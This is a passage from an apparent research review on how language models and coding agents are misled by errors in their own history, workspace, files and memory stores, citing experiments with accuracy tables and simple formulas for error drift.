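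The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion. All except the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. The models could look up values or add two numbers almost perfectly when that was the whole task, but they had trouble when they had to look up values and keep a running total at the same time.

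The researchers then replaced the models' earlier replies with histories that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the history had no errors, accuracy was lower than at turn 1, so length itself reduced accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. Length can't explain that further drop, because the histories had the same number of turns and the same format.

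Larger models lost less accuracy as the history grew longer. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a healed history. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is a side effect of in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals gives the model examples of bad arithmetic, and a model that is better at continuing text may continue this pattern too.

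The paper didn't test this explanation directly, but it fits the results better than copying does. The right total is usually one that hasn't appeared before, so a model that copied an old total would do about as badly after a healed history as after a corrupted one.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in failed agent runs that other researchers had annotated. They counted runs whose annotations described an agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. These made up about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, 33% in WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants. Nobody reran these agents with the errors in their histories corrected. An agent facing a task it can't do will also repeat its mistakes, so the percentages show how often failures resembled self-conditioning, and the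 share it actually caused could be much lower.

### Qwen3 with thinking switched on

Past errors had much less effect on thinking models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right.

Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained the models to produce a correct answer instead of a likely continuation. The setup also deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help by making the model reason from scratch each turn. The models' reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. They didn't need those answers, because they could recompute the total from the dictionary and the words named so far, which were all still in the context.

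Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma 3 models still made more errors when their history contained more errors, even though it also included written reasoning for every turn. When the researchers removed the old reasoning, the models stopped reasoning altogether, so this experiment couldn't distinguish between the two explanations.

### Failed drafts of the same problem

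In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on eight tasks in mathematics, science, code and puzzles. Each model attempted problems both from scratch and after reading one or two wrong solutions, which it was told to check first. For most of the open-weight models, reading one wrong solution lowered accuracy on competition mathematics by 10 to 20 percentage points.

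The table shows results for 21 problems from a 2025 mathematics tournament and 653 Game of 24 puzzles, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. The researchers tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro only on the tournament problems because of the cost.

| Model | Mathematics, no draft | Mathematics, one wrong draft | Game of 24, no draft | Game of 24, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
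| GPT-5 | 91% | 85% | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 99% | – | – |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61% | 49% | 77% | 57% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 59% | 21% | 78% | 42% |
| Qwen3-32B | 50% | 37% | 78% | 43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42% | 34% | 76% | 33% |

A solution to the Game of 24 can be drawn as a tree of arithmetic operations, so the researchers could measure how much two solutions differed by counting the edits needed to turn one tree into the other. Solutions that a model wrote after reading a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions it wrote from scratch. The models apparently reused the draft's approach even when they didn't copy its answer.

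Telling the model that the draft was wrong helped only sometimes. It cut Qwen3-32B's loss on the Game of 24 from 35 points to 18, but GPT-OSS-120B did worse with the warning than without it on all four mathematics sets. On MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, five of the six models tested with the warning did better than they did with no draft, probably because the warning rules out one of the options.

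These losses don't isolate the effect of self-conditioning, because the prompts with a draft differ from those without one in length and instructions as well as in errors. When the researchers dropped the instruction to check the draft first, GPT-OSS-20B scored 42% on the tournament problems instead of 21%, so more than half of its loss depended on that instruction. Some of the drafts also came from other models.

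The evidence for the strongest models is limited. Averaged over the four mathematics sets, which contain only 60 problems in total, one wrong draft lowered GPT-5's accuracy by about 3 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by about 2.

### The same wrong answer several times over

*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) reports larger losses from a more extreme setup. The history shows the user asking the same question several times and the model giving the same wrong answer each time, and then the user asks once more. Nobody tells the model it was wrong. The ten models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Pro and seven models with 2 to 9 billion parameters.

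For the three large models, Nam and colleagues report an average loss of 38% in mathematics and 40% in coding. These figures combine two kinds of error. Only wrong answers that appeared as the model's own earlier reply concern self-conditioning, and for these the loss was 37% in mathematics and 36% in coding. When the user suggested the wrong answer, the loss was 39% in mathematics and 45% in coding.

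Repeating the planted mistake lowered accuracy further. Across six multiple-choice tests, three of the small models lost 10–42% of their accuracy after one planted mistake and 24–62% after five. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each, the seven small models chose the planted mistake in 65–94% of their wrong answers after seeing it five times. Choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%.

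Models showed a similar tendency to repeat correct or harmless answers. On one set of open-ended questions from real users, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 49 different replies in 50 attempts. When its context already contained one of its own replies five times, it gave only about 8 different replies. Much of what *Pigeonholing* measures may therefore be a general tendency to repeat whatever is in the context, which lowers accuracy only when the repeated content is wrong.

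The setup is also unlike most agent work, where a bad command usually produces an error message. A user who asks the same question five times without objecting to the answer gives the model little reason to change it.

### Why the results differ

Differences in the models tested can't be the whole explanation, because Sinha and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both tested Qwen3 with thinking switched on. *Pigeonholing* adds little evidence on this point. Its clearest case is Gemini 2.5 Pro, which could use up to 2,048 thinking tokens and still lost accuracy on the mathematics problems.

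The most likely explanation is that the models could ignore the earlier errors in one experiment but not in the other. A thinking model can recompute a running sum without looking at its old totals, and Qwen3's reasoning suggests that it did. In the other experiment, the failed draft was an attempt at the same question the model had to answer, and the prompt included an instruction to read it. A coding agent on its third attempt to fix a bug is in a similar position. An agent processing unrelated invoices can more easily ignore its earlier work.

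The histories also differ in how much old reasoning they contain. Both groups deleted the models' private thinking from earlier turns. This left only a number per turn in the running-sum task, but the failed drafts still contained a written solution with its steps. A model can build on the method in a wrong solution more easily than on a wrong number. The results for Gemma 3, whose histories did include reasoning, fit this explanation, although the Gemma 3 models weren't thinking models.

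The difficulty of the problems could also matter. Cheng and colleagues kept only problems that strong open models sometimes solved and sometimes failed, so a model might not have been able to tell that a draft was wrong. But some models did badly even after noticing the error. In runs where GPT-OSS-20B correctly judged the draft to be wrong, it solved 28% of a set of competition problems, compared with 52% when it started from scratch. Nemotron-32B did better after rejecting the draft, solving 93% compared with 84% from scratch. The 28% and 93% figures leave out runs in which the model missed the error, so if anything they should overstate how well both models do when given a wrong draft.

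Nam and colleagues found that a model's original accuracy on a question was a poor predictor of its accuracy after seeing planted mistakes. They had expected the mistakes to lower accuracy more on hard questions. Their result makes difficulty a weaker explanation than the other two, at least for small models that don't think at length.

None of these experiments varies the three factors one at a time. A useful test would give a thinking model failed solutions to other problems, as long and as detailed as the drafts in *Contextual Drag*. If accuracy held up, the damage would have to come from seeing a failed attempt at the same problem. Until someone runs such a test, the finding that thinking removes self-conditioning is best limited to tasks where the model can work out the answer again from inputs that are still correct.

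### When fresh reasoning follows later events

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separately tests the effects of whether the model reasons at the current step and whether its earlier reasoning stays in context, which the running-sum experiment changed together. The agent has to archive unlocked log files without touching locked ones, and it starts with a list of which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job flips the lock on one file and announces the file's name, but not whether it is now locked. If `beta.log` starts locked and is announced twice, it is locked again. All the announcements stay in context, so the agent can always work out which files are locked.

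Fresh reasoning greatly reduced the share of attempts to move or delete a file that hit a locked one. For Qwen3-8B, the share fell from 22.8% to between 1.4% and 2.3%, depending on how much of the earlier text stayed in view. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

Keeping the old reasoning made little difference for Qwen3-8B in these short episodes. In episodes twice as long, it lowered the error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. This counts against the idea that thinking models do well mainly because they can't see their old reasoning. But an agent that makes so few mistakes has presumably written mostly correct reasoning, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of keeping bad reasoning.

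The same study also tested notes that were true when the agent wrote them but false later. In 75 cases, a note said that a file was unlocked, but a later announcement meant that it was now locked. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 cases when its notes were in view and in only 10 when they weren't.

With both the notes and fresh reasoning, the agent still moved the locked file in 21 cases. To test whether it was responding to the announcement, the researchers compared each case with a copy that had no announcement, and did the same for files that became unlocked. They scored the response on a scale where 0 means no net change in the agent's moves and 1 means it always changed them as the change in lock status required. Fresh reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.07 to 0.33 and Qwen3.5-9B's from 0.11 to 0.31. Both agents therefore responded more to later events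 when they reasoned, but they still missed many.

In all 21 remaining errors, the same file had already changed at least once, and the agent seems to have confused the announcements. When the researchers marked each announcement with its place in the sequence, errors fell from 26 to 13 in a new run of the same cases.

In a test on saved decisions, Qwen3-8B hit a locked file in 49% of its attempts without reasoning and 6% with its own reasoning. A row of dots of the same length had almost no effect, so the content of the reasoning mattered. An accurate table of all the locks, placed directly before the command, lowered the rate only to 32%. Apparently the agent needed to work out what the state meant for its next command, as well as know the state.

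Agents also followed reasoning that was wrong for their situation. Qwen3-8B received histories in which a file was locked, with reasoning inserted that it had written for a version where the file was unlocked. It moved the locked file in 43 of 114 cases, compared with none when it used its own reasoning for the locked version. Fresh reasoning can protect an agent from an outdated note, but a mistake in that reasoning can lead directly to a wrong action. Both models are small and the environment has only four files, so larger agents may behave differently.

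### Early assumptions in conversations

Researchers deliberately wrote most of the errors discussed so far into the history, but models also make errors unprompted in ordinary conversations. Laban and colleagues showed this in 2025 by splitting complete instructions into pieces and giving the model one piece per turn. According to *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025), models did 39% worse on average than when they got the whole instruction at once. They often settled on an interpretation before they had all the information and kept it even when a later message contradicted it.

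Newer models still have this problem. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li et al., 2026) repeated the comparison with 627 instructions and five models. On a scale from 0 to 1, splitting the instruction lowered the average score by 0.14 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.16 for Grok 4.5 and 0.22 for Qwen3-14B, the largest drop of the five.

To find out how much of the loss from splitting the instructions came from the models' own replies, the researchers replaced every reply before the last with "Acknowledged" and had the models write their final answers again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, so most of the average loss of about 0.19 remained. Padding the replacement to the length of the original replies gave almost the same gain, so the shorter context probably doesn't explain the improvement.

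The average change was small, but some kinds of task showed large effects, in both directions. The score rose by 0.22 on tasks that require function calls. It fell by 0.13 on coding tasks, perhaps because the earlier replies contained useful code. Among tasks with a right or wrong answer, 51% of the failures became successes and 15% of the successes became failures.

Some answers would have changed on any second attempt, so the researchers also reran 40 of Qwen3-14B's conversations without editing them. Replacing the old replies raised the score by 0.36 more than a plain rerun did. These conversations had gone badly, so one would expect the largest gains from them, but the difference is too big to be luck. A model's own replies can therefore ruin a conversation, even though they account for only a small part of the average loss.

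### A correct transcript over a faulty workspace

The running-sum task has no workspace, so correcting the transcript removes the error completely. But if an agent has saved a wrong value in a database, correcting the transcript leaves that value in place. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this case in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*.

One experiment used a benchmark in which an agent fills in a plan, such as a week's meals or venues. The experiment started from 319 runs, each saved at a point where the agent had entered a wrong value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then continued from exactly the same state with different versions of the transcript. The score is the share of the next few unfinished or wrong entries that were correct at the end.

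| Transcript | Entries correct at the end |
|---|---|
| Original, with the error in view | 50% |
| Original plus a note with no useful content | 51% |
| Original plus a note that identifies the error and gives the right value | 66% |
| Rewritten as if the agent had entered the right value | 44% |

The rewritten transcript, the closest equivalent of a healed history, contained the right value but led to worse results than leaving the error in view. A model that simply copied what it saw should have done better with the rewritten version. The model may have treated the corrected entry as finished and left it alone. That can't fully explain the loss, because about two thirds of it was on other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part.

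The useful note came from the user, while the rewritten step appeared as the agent's own action. This could explain some of the gap between them, since models may give more weight to a user's correction than to the record of their own actions.

A second experiment used a set of simulated everyday apps. After the agent tried to change a database, the researchers independently varied whether the transcript reported success or failure and whether the database actually contained the change. The table gives the share of tasks that the two models went on to complete.

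| | Change missing from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript reports failure | 45% | 38% |
| Transcript reports success | 28% | 49% |

The models did worse after a false report than after an accurate one, whether the false report was of success or of failure. After a false report of success, they often failed to make the missing change. After a false report of failure, they sometimes repeated a change that had already been made. In tasks where the change added a row to a table, Claude Sonnet 5 added the row again in 51% of runs, compared with 4% after an accurate report. The failure message also included a statement that no data had changed, which may have encouraged the repetition.

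## How an agent's edits mislead its later work on the same files

Pakhomov and colleagues put false reports into the transcript. Even when every report in the transcript is accurate, an agent can mislead itself by changing files it will later read and test.

### From one edit to the next

After an agent edits files, its searches return lines from the changed files and its tests run the changed code. The agent uses these results to choose its next edit, which changes the files again.

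In the invented example of the helper that returns milliseconds, suppose that at step 60 the agent runs the whole program and sees it stop retrying after 30 milliseconds. The helper, the retry code and the passing test all use milliseconds. Only the line `timeout = 30` in the configuration doesn't match, so the agent changes it to `timeout = 30000`. The program now retries for 30 seconds, as it should, but every other module reads this setting in seconds and will wait for more than eight hours.

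Each of these edits was reasonable given what the agent had just read. The last one also removed the best nearby evidence that the project uses seconds, so the next search will support the mistake even more strongly.

An edit also makes older text in the context out of date. *Editing as Language* (2026) describes a run in which an agent had read the same function five times while fixing it, so four of the five copies were obsolete. Test results from before the latest edit are stale too. The transcript's order shows which copy or result is the latest, but the model has to account for that order every time it uses one.

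### Reaching the right code and losing it

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, looked for the stage at which coding agents go wrong. They collected 16,758 recorded runs by seven models in three harnesses, on two sets of real software problems, and compared each failed run with the developers' own fix. Each failure went into the first of these groups that applied:

- Search: the agent opened fewer than half of the files that the developers' fix changed.
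- Read: it opened the files but saw fewer than half of the functions that the fix changed.
- Edit target: it saw the functions but edited fewer than half of them.
- Edit quality: it edited at least half of them, but its patch still failed the tests.

One of the problem sets was SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 issues from Python projects. In the SWE-Agent harness, 57% of the failures on this set were edit-quality failures, meaning that the agent found the right place but produced a wrong patch. For the five stronger models, the share was 65–69%. On the other set, which covers four programming languages, only 19% of failures were of this kind, and the most common problem was not finding the right files.

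The 57% comes to 914 failures. Kim and colleagues sorted them with a rule based on how often the agent edited the right file and how much its edits overlapped with the developers' fix.

| What happened | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated edits that never settled (thrashing) | 266 | 29.1% |
| A nearly correct fix that a later edit damaged | 97 | 10.6% |
| Right place, wrong logic | 302 | 33.0% |
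| Wrong function in the right file | 161 | 17.6% |
| Incomplete fix | 72 | 7.9% |
| No use of the editing tool on the right file | 16 | 1.8% |

The first two rows together make up 39.7%. Kim and colleagues call them coherence collapse, meaning that the agent reached the right code and then abandoned or damaged its progress.

In one case of thrashing, GPT-5 had to fix how the web framework Django reads two-digit years in dates. It edited the right function at turn 22 and again at turn 28. The editing tool replaces a passage only if the agent quotes its current text exactly. At turns 34 and 42, the agent quoted text that its earlier edits had changed, so both commands failed. The agent then gave up on that file, and its final patch changed an unrelated file.

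Thrashing accounted for 10.5% of failures in the shortest quarter of the 914 runs and 52.9% in the longest. This doesn't show that a long transcript causes thrashing, because an agent that can't settle on a fix will keep going, and a short run has less room for the three edits the rule requires. The rule also doesn't check whether any of those edits survived, so it may count agents that steadily refined a wrong idea as thrashing.

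Damage to a nearly correct fix made up 10–11% of failures in every quarter. In longer runs, more steps passed between the good edit and the bad one, but the share stayed the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that a degraded long context can't fully explain coherence collapse. That seems right, but these are shares of failed runs, so if long runs fail more often, the risk of damage per run could still grow with length.

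It is less certain how many of these 97 agents had a working fix. In 5 cases, an intermediate edit was identical to the developers' fix and passes the full test suite, so submitting a saved copy would have solved the task. In another 25, the edit closely matched the developers' fix. In 66, it matched only partially, and those agents may never have had a correct patch.

One of the five certain cases is another Django issue. At turn 34, Qwen3-32B solved the problem by adding exactly the check that the developers had added. Fourteen steps later it made the same change again, but quoted a larger block of code to replace. The replacement left out a neighbouring line that the program needed, which broke the solution.

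A second researcher labelled 100 of the failures without seeing the rule's labels. With the categories reduced to three, the researcher's labels matched the rule's on 90 failures. The researcher labelled the other 10 as coherence collapse and the rule did not, so the rule may undercount coherence collapse. Changing the rule's thresholds moved the share between 36% and 56%. All seven models date from 2025, and the classification covers only one harness.

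*SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced this harness, found that just over half of GPT-4 Turbo's runs included an edit that failed an automatic check for code errors. The agent usually recovered, but its odds of recovering fell as failed edits accumulated. Difficult files could also explain this pattern, since they would cause more failed edits and slower recovery.

### When another revision does harm

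The Django case raises the question of whether an agent should keep revising a program that may already be correct. Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) studied this in *Looping Is Not Reliability*, using 30 small Python functions that contained bugs. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, revised each function three times, even if it had already become correct. After each revision, the model received the pass/fail result of the tests and up to three of the failures.

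| | After revision 1 | After revision 2 | After revision 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct now | 0.820 | 0.673 | 0.693 |
| Correct at some point | 0.820 | 0.847 | 0.853 |

The second row measures how often the agent has found a correct program in any round so far, so it can't fall. Reporting only that measure would make more revisions look better, even though the share of current programs that were correct fell by almost 15 percentage points in one round.

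Gao and colleagues describe a revision with two probabilities. Let α be the chance that it makes a wrong program correct, and β the chance that it makes a correct program wrong. If a share q of programs is correct now, the share after one more revision is:

q′ = q(1 − β) + (1 − q)α

Subtracting q gives the change:

q′ − q = (1 − q)α − qβ

The first term is what the revision repairs and the second is what it breaks. The change is negative when qβ is larger than (1 − q)α, which means:

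q > α / (α + β)

The published shares are enough to calculate both probabilities for the second revision. Of 150 runs, 123 were correct after the first revision and 101 after the second. The number that had ever been correct rose from 123 to 127, so the second revision repaired 4 of the 27 wrong programs, and α was 0.15. Since only 101 were correct afterward, it must also have broken 26 of the 123 correct programs, so β was 0.21. The threshold is 0.15 / (0.15 + 0.21), or about 0.41. Before the second revision, 82% of programs were correct, far above that threshold.

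A more careful agent would have a higher threshold. If α is 0.3 and β is only 0.03, another revision helps on average until the program is about 91% likely to be correct. A program that has just passed a good set of tests may well be above that.

The probabilities α and β changed from round to round. If they had stayed the same, about 87 programs would have been correct after the third revision, but 104 were. The programs that survived the second revision may have been harder to break, and the newly broken ones easier to repair. The type of feedback also mattered. When the model saw only whether the tests had passed, the share of correct programs was 0.70, 0.70 and 0.72, so repeated revision isn't harmful in itself.

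One reason for a low α is that a model can get stuck on its first program. Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, studied programming tasks that four Qwen2.5 models had failed to solve in a first attempt and five repairs. On one benchmark, six new attempts that ignored the old program solved 22.4% of these tasks. A second run of the same repair loop would presumably have solved some of them too, so this figure overstates the advantage of starting again. More direct evidence is that 28% of the repair attempts returned exactly the same program. This fell to 8% when the model was given the values of the program's variables during the failing test.

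### Stale test results on identical programs

After an agent repairs a program, its context may still contain the old failure report. An experiment could test whether such reports do harm by giving some agents current test results and others old ones. Comparing how often each group breaks a correct program can mislead, because the results also affect which programs become correct.

Suppose there are 70 easy tasks and 30 hard ones. A later revision breaks 5% of correct programs on easy tasks and 25% on hard tasks, whether the agent sees current or old results. Agents that see current results solve all 100 tasks and later break 11 programs, or 11%. Agents that see old results solve only the easy tasks and later break 3.5 of 70, or 5%. The rate is more than twice as high with current results only because those agents also solved the hard tasks, where revisions break more programs.

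Gao and colleagues avoided this problem by saving the programs first. For 27 of the 30 tasks, they had both a wrong version and a version that passed every test. They gave the model identical copies of these versions with different kinds of feedback and let it make one revision, which could leave the code unchanged. Because every group started with the same programs, any systematic difference must come from the feedback. They ran each combination five times with Qwen2.5-7B and five times with the larger Qwen2.5-14B, for 2,430 revisions in all.

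The table shows how many of the 135 correct programs each model broke. A trace here is the report of test results and failures described above. The stale trace came from the wrong version of the same program, but the prompt presented it as current.

| Feedback on a correct program | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| Current pass or fail result | 0 | 4 |
| Current trace | 5 | 4 |
| No test result | 0 | 10 |
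| Neutral text as long as a trace | 2 | 17 |
| Stale trace | 12 | 34 |

The 14B model broke 34 programs with a stale trace and 4 with a current one. The difference was 22.2 percentage points (95% interval 8.9 to 37.0) and remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The model also broke 17 programs after reading the neutral text, which contained nothing about the program, so not all of this damage comes from the false report. A current trace of a correct program shows that the tests passed, which is a good reason to leave the code alone, and the neutral text gives no such reason. The stale trace did more damage than the neutral text, but the 12.6-point difference was no longer significant after the correction. None of the differences for the 7B model was significant either.

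One function should encrypt text by shifting each letter 4 places, but the wrong version shifted it by 12. Given a stale trace, the old report of that version's failure, the 7B model changed the 4 back to 12 in all five attempts. The trace's inputs and expected outputs were correct, and only its claim that the current program had failed was false. The 14B model didn't make this mistake, but on each of two other functions it broke the correct program in all five attempts with a stale trace and in at most one of five with neutral text.

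In a real transcript, the old result comes before the edit that made it obsolete, so an agent has a chance to notice. The experiment removed that chance. But in Mouseli and Moayedi's study of locked files, small models could see the full order of events and still often acted on notes that later events had made false.

### When someone else makes the bad edit

If faulty code in the workspace misleads agents, it should do so no matter who wrote it. Tan, Meng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SWE-Touch* with a simulated user who edits the project while the agent works on it. They ran nine models on 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. When the agent reached the relevant code, the harness changed about seven lines there and sent a message from the user about the change. It could do this up to three times. The edits looked plausible but conflicted with the task, so even the developers' own fix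 failed the tests when combined with one of them.

The edits lowered the share of tasks solved by 7.7 percentage points on average. The loss was 1.3 points for GPT 5.5, 1.8 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 16.5 for Qwen3-Coder-480B. Qwen 3.7 Max and DeepSeek V4 Pro each solved about 75% of tasks when working alone, but lost 4.8 and 11.0 points, respectively.

The interruption itself doesn't seem to have caused the problem. When the simulated user made small edits that fitted the task, the average for seven models changed by only 0.1 points. The researchers also tested the message and the edit separately on four models. The table gives the change in percentage points.

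| Model | Message only | Edit only | Edit and message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −2.0 |
| GLM 5.1 | +2.5 | −4.0 | −1.5 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 0.0 | −9.5 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | +3.0 | −2.5 | −3.0 |

One point represents only two tasks, so most of these differences could be due to chance. Still, all four models did worse after a silent edit, while the message alone had no consistent effect. MiniMax M2.7 lost most of its accuracy because of the code, not because it deferred to what the user said.

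Tan and colleagues then examined failed runs on tasks that the same model had usually solved alone. In 63.3% of them, the final program still had the faulty behaviour of the user's code. Claude Opus 4.8 left it there in only 17.2% of its failures and more often replaced it with a different wrong fix. Models that more often changed or removed the user's code tended to lose less accuracy.

A silent edit resembles an agent's own forgotten mistake, since the code doesn't show who wrote it. But an agent's own edit usually appears in its transcript with the agent's reasons for it, which might help the agent find the mistake or make it more confident that the code is right. Another difference is that the simulated user could restore the faulty code after the agent had removed it. A closer test would place the same bad edit in every workspace and attribute it to the agent in half of the transcripts.

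### Code that the agent has to keep extending

An agent that builds a program in stages has to work with the results of its early decisions. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) contains 36 programming problems with 196 stages in total. At each stage the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation, so its early decisions can affect its later work only through the workspace. The specifications describe how the program should behave and let the agent choose the internal design. The agent never sees the tests.

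In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first stage covers only Python, the second adds JavaScript and C++, and the fifth adds three more languages. An agent that puts Python-specific rules throughout its program in the first stage will have to rewrite much of the program later.

None of the 15 models solved a whole problem. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages, and *RepoTrace* (Liu, Cheng et al., 2026) still cited this as the benchmark's best result in October 2026. The score is strict because each stage repeats all the tests from earlier stages, so one uncorrected mistake makes the model fail every later stage. Without the repeated tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. It passed the tests for the main functions, which the specification states explicitly, at 66.8% of stages.

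Across all models, the share of stages that passed these main tests fell from 64.6% at the start of a problem to 35.5% at the end, but the later specifications may be harder. Unlike Pan and colleagues in their paired runs, the researchers didn't give agents well-written code at a late stage for comparison, so the drop doesn't show how much damage the agents' own code did.

*SlopCodeBench* also measures the code itself. Cyclomatic complexity counts the independent paths through a function, and it grows with every added condition or loop. Each function gets a mass:

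mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Structural erosion is the share of a program's total mass that is in functions with complexity above 10. For example, a function with complexity 30 and 100 lines has a mass of 300. Ten functions, each with complexity 3 and 25 lines, have a mass of 15 each, or 150 together. A program with these eleven functions has an erosion of 300/450, or 67%.

Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code, compared with 34% in 473 open-source Python projects. It rose over the course of a problem in 77% of the agents' runs. In one problem, the main function written by Claude Opus 4.7 grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. It ended up handling seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pieces of code instead of one shared function.

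The experiments with prompts don't support the conclusion that eroded code causes the later failures. A prompt that warned against wordy and overcomplicated code cut GPT 5.5's erosion from 49% to 21%, but the share of stages at which the model passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. For the three models tested, such prompts generally made the code better at the start but didn't stop it from getting worse at later stages. Erosion may make code harder for people to maintain but have little effect on whether an agent's next change works.

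Liu and colleagues suggest a more specific cause. They analysed runs on EvoCode-Bench, a set of 26 tasks in which the agent keeps both its code and its session over 5 to 15 rounds. The pass rate fell from 46.7% in early rounds to 7.7% in late ones. In failed rounds after the first, 55% of the changes to source files were outside the files that a human-written solution changed. One agent that had to change how a program undoes a failed operation rewrote a shared file that handled many other commands and left out the `validate` command, which had worked until then.

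The 55% would be easier to interpret alongside the same figure for successful rounds, since an agent may have organised its program differently from the human solution. But Liu and colleagues also tested a remedy, in which their harness analysed the code before each round and gave the agent a list of the files the new requirement probably concerned and the files that depended on them. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the average share of rounds passed rose from 16% to 37%, and errors in previously working functions fell by 57%. The agent still had to extend its own code, so much of the loss must have come from not knowing which parts of that code to change.

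### Documents edited many times

Programs come with tests, but repeated editing can also damage documents that nobody checks. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) found this in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, using documents from 52 fields, including accounting, recipes and music notation. They gave a model pairs of opposite instructions, such as to split a ledger into one file per category and then merge the files in date order. A perfect model would return the original document. The researchers chained ten such pairs, making 20 edits, and measured how much of the original content remained intact.

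Every edit took place in a new session, so damage could pass from one edit to the next only through the document. If a model changes 200 grams of butter to 800 in one session, it sees only the 800 in the next and has no earlier version to compare it with.

After 20 edits, Gemini 3.1 Pro had preserved 80.9% of the content, Claude Opus 4.6 73.1% and GPT 5.4 71.5%. The average for all 19 models was about 50%, though 17 of them preserved Python code almost perfectly. The four models tested with simple tools for reading files, writing files and running code lost about 6 points more on average with the tools than without them, perhaps because they usually still rewrote the files by hand. *DocOps* (2026), which tests agents on documents in their original file formats, also found that performance fell substantially on tasks that required keeping track of a document's state for longer.

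A few large errors accounted for about 80% of the total loss. Laban and colleagues called these critical failures, defined as pairs of edits that lowered the score by at least 10 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro had at least one in 38% of its runs. In pairs without a critical failure, models often preserved the document almost perfectly.

The damage clearly accumulates, but the averages give no evidence that it speeds up as documents get worse. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% of the content after the first pair of edits. If every pair had preserved the same share of what was left, 55.6% would have remained after ten pairs, but 71.5% did. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also preserved more than a constant rate would predict. The effect of document size grew more slowly than the number of edits. Each additional 1,000 tokens lowered the share GPT 5.4 preserved by about 0.7 points after one pair and 3.6 after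 ten, whereas a constant loss per pair would have made the drop 7 points after ten.

These averages mix easy documents with hard ones, and the hard ones lose most of their content early. As with the hazard rates that Ord and Zhao examined, the average loss could therefore slow down even if damage to a document makes further errors in it more likely. The design with frozen programs would also work here. Researchers would ask a model to make the same edit to an original document and a damaged copy of it, then compare how much content each loses.

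## Notes, summaries and searches shaped by the agent's own conclusions

An agent that keeps editing a document can destroy the only correct copy. Many note stores avoid this because the agent adds new notes without changing the old ones. But wrong notes can still come to outnumber a correct one, and the agent may miss it because it usually reads only a few notes at a time.

### How a wrong note gains copies

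Suppose an agent's memory contains several notes about a company's revenue, and one gives 68.31 million instead of the correct 68.91 million. The agent retrieves a few notes, answers a question from them and saves its answer as a new note. If it repeats the wrong figure, the memory holds two wrong notes, and the next retrieval is more likely to include one. After several rounds, the copies look like independent sources that agree, although they all come from one error.

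Chen and colleagues measured this cycle in *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*. They invented companies so that no model could know the right figure from its training. Each store began with ten records of one figure, and the false records had a single wrong digit. At each of 150 steps, the harness drew eight records at random, the model answered an ordinary question about the figure, and the harness added the answer to the store. The harness never removed any records.

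### The copy function

Let f be the share of false records in the store, n the number of records in it, and k the number the agent retrieves. The copy function γ(φ) is the chance that the model writes a false record when a share φ of the retrieved records is false. Averaging it over the retrievals that a store could produce gives γ_eff(f), the chance that the next record is false. On average, one new record changes f by:

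(γ_eff(f) − f) / (n + 1)

The share of false records in the store tends to rise if the model's new records are false more often than the existing ones. A model that repeated one retrieved record at random would write false records exactly as often as they occur, so the share would not tend to rise or fall.

Suppose a model retrieves three of ten records at random and adds a new record that repeats the majority. If six of the ten are false, 80 of the 120 possible retrievals contain at least two false records, so the new record is false with probability 2/3 and the expected false share rises from 60% to 60.6%. If four are false, the probability is 1/3 and the expected share falls from 40% to 39.4%, because the drift changes direction at an even split.

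The drift in this example is tiny compared with the effect of a single write. If six of ten records are false, the next record raises the false share to 64% if it is false and lowers it to 55% if it is true. In a store of 1,000 records, one write changes the share by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

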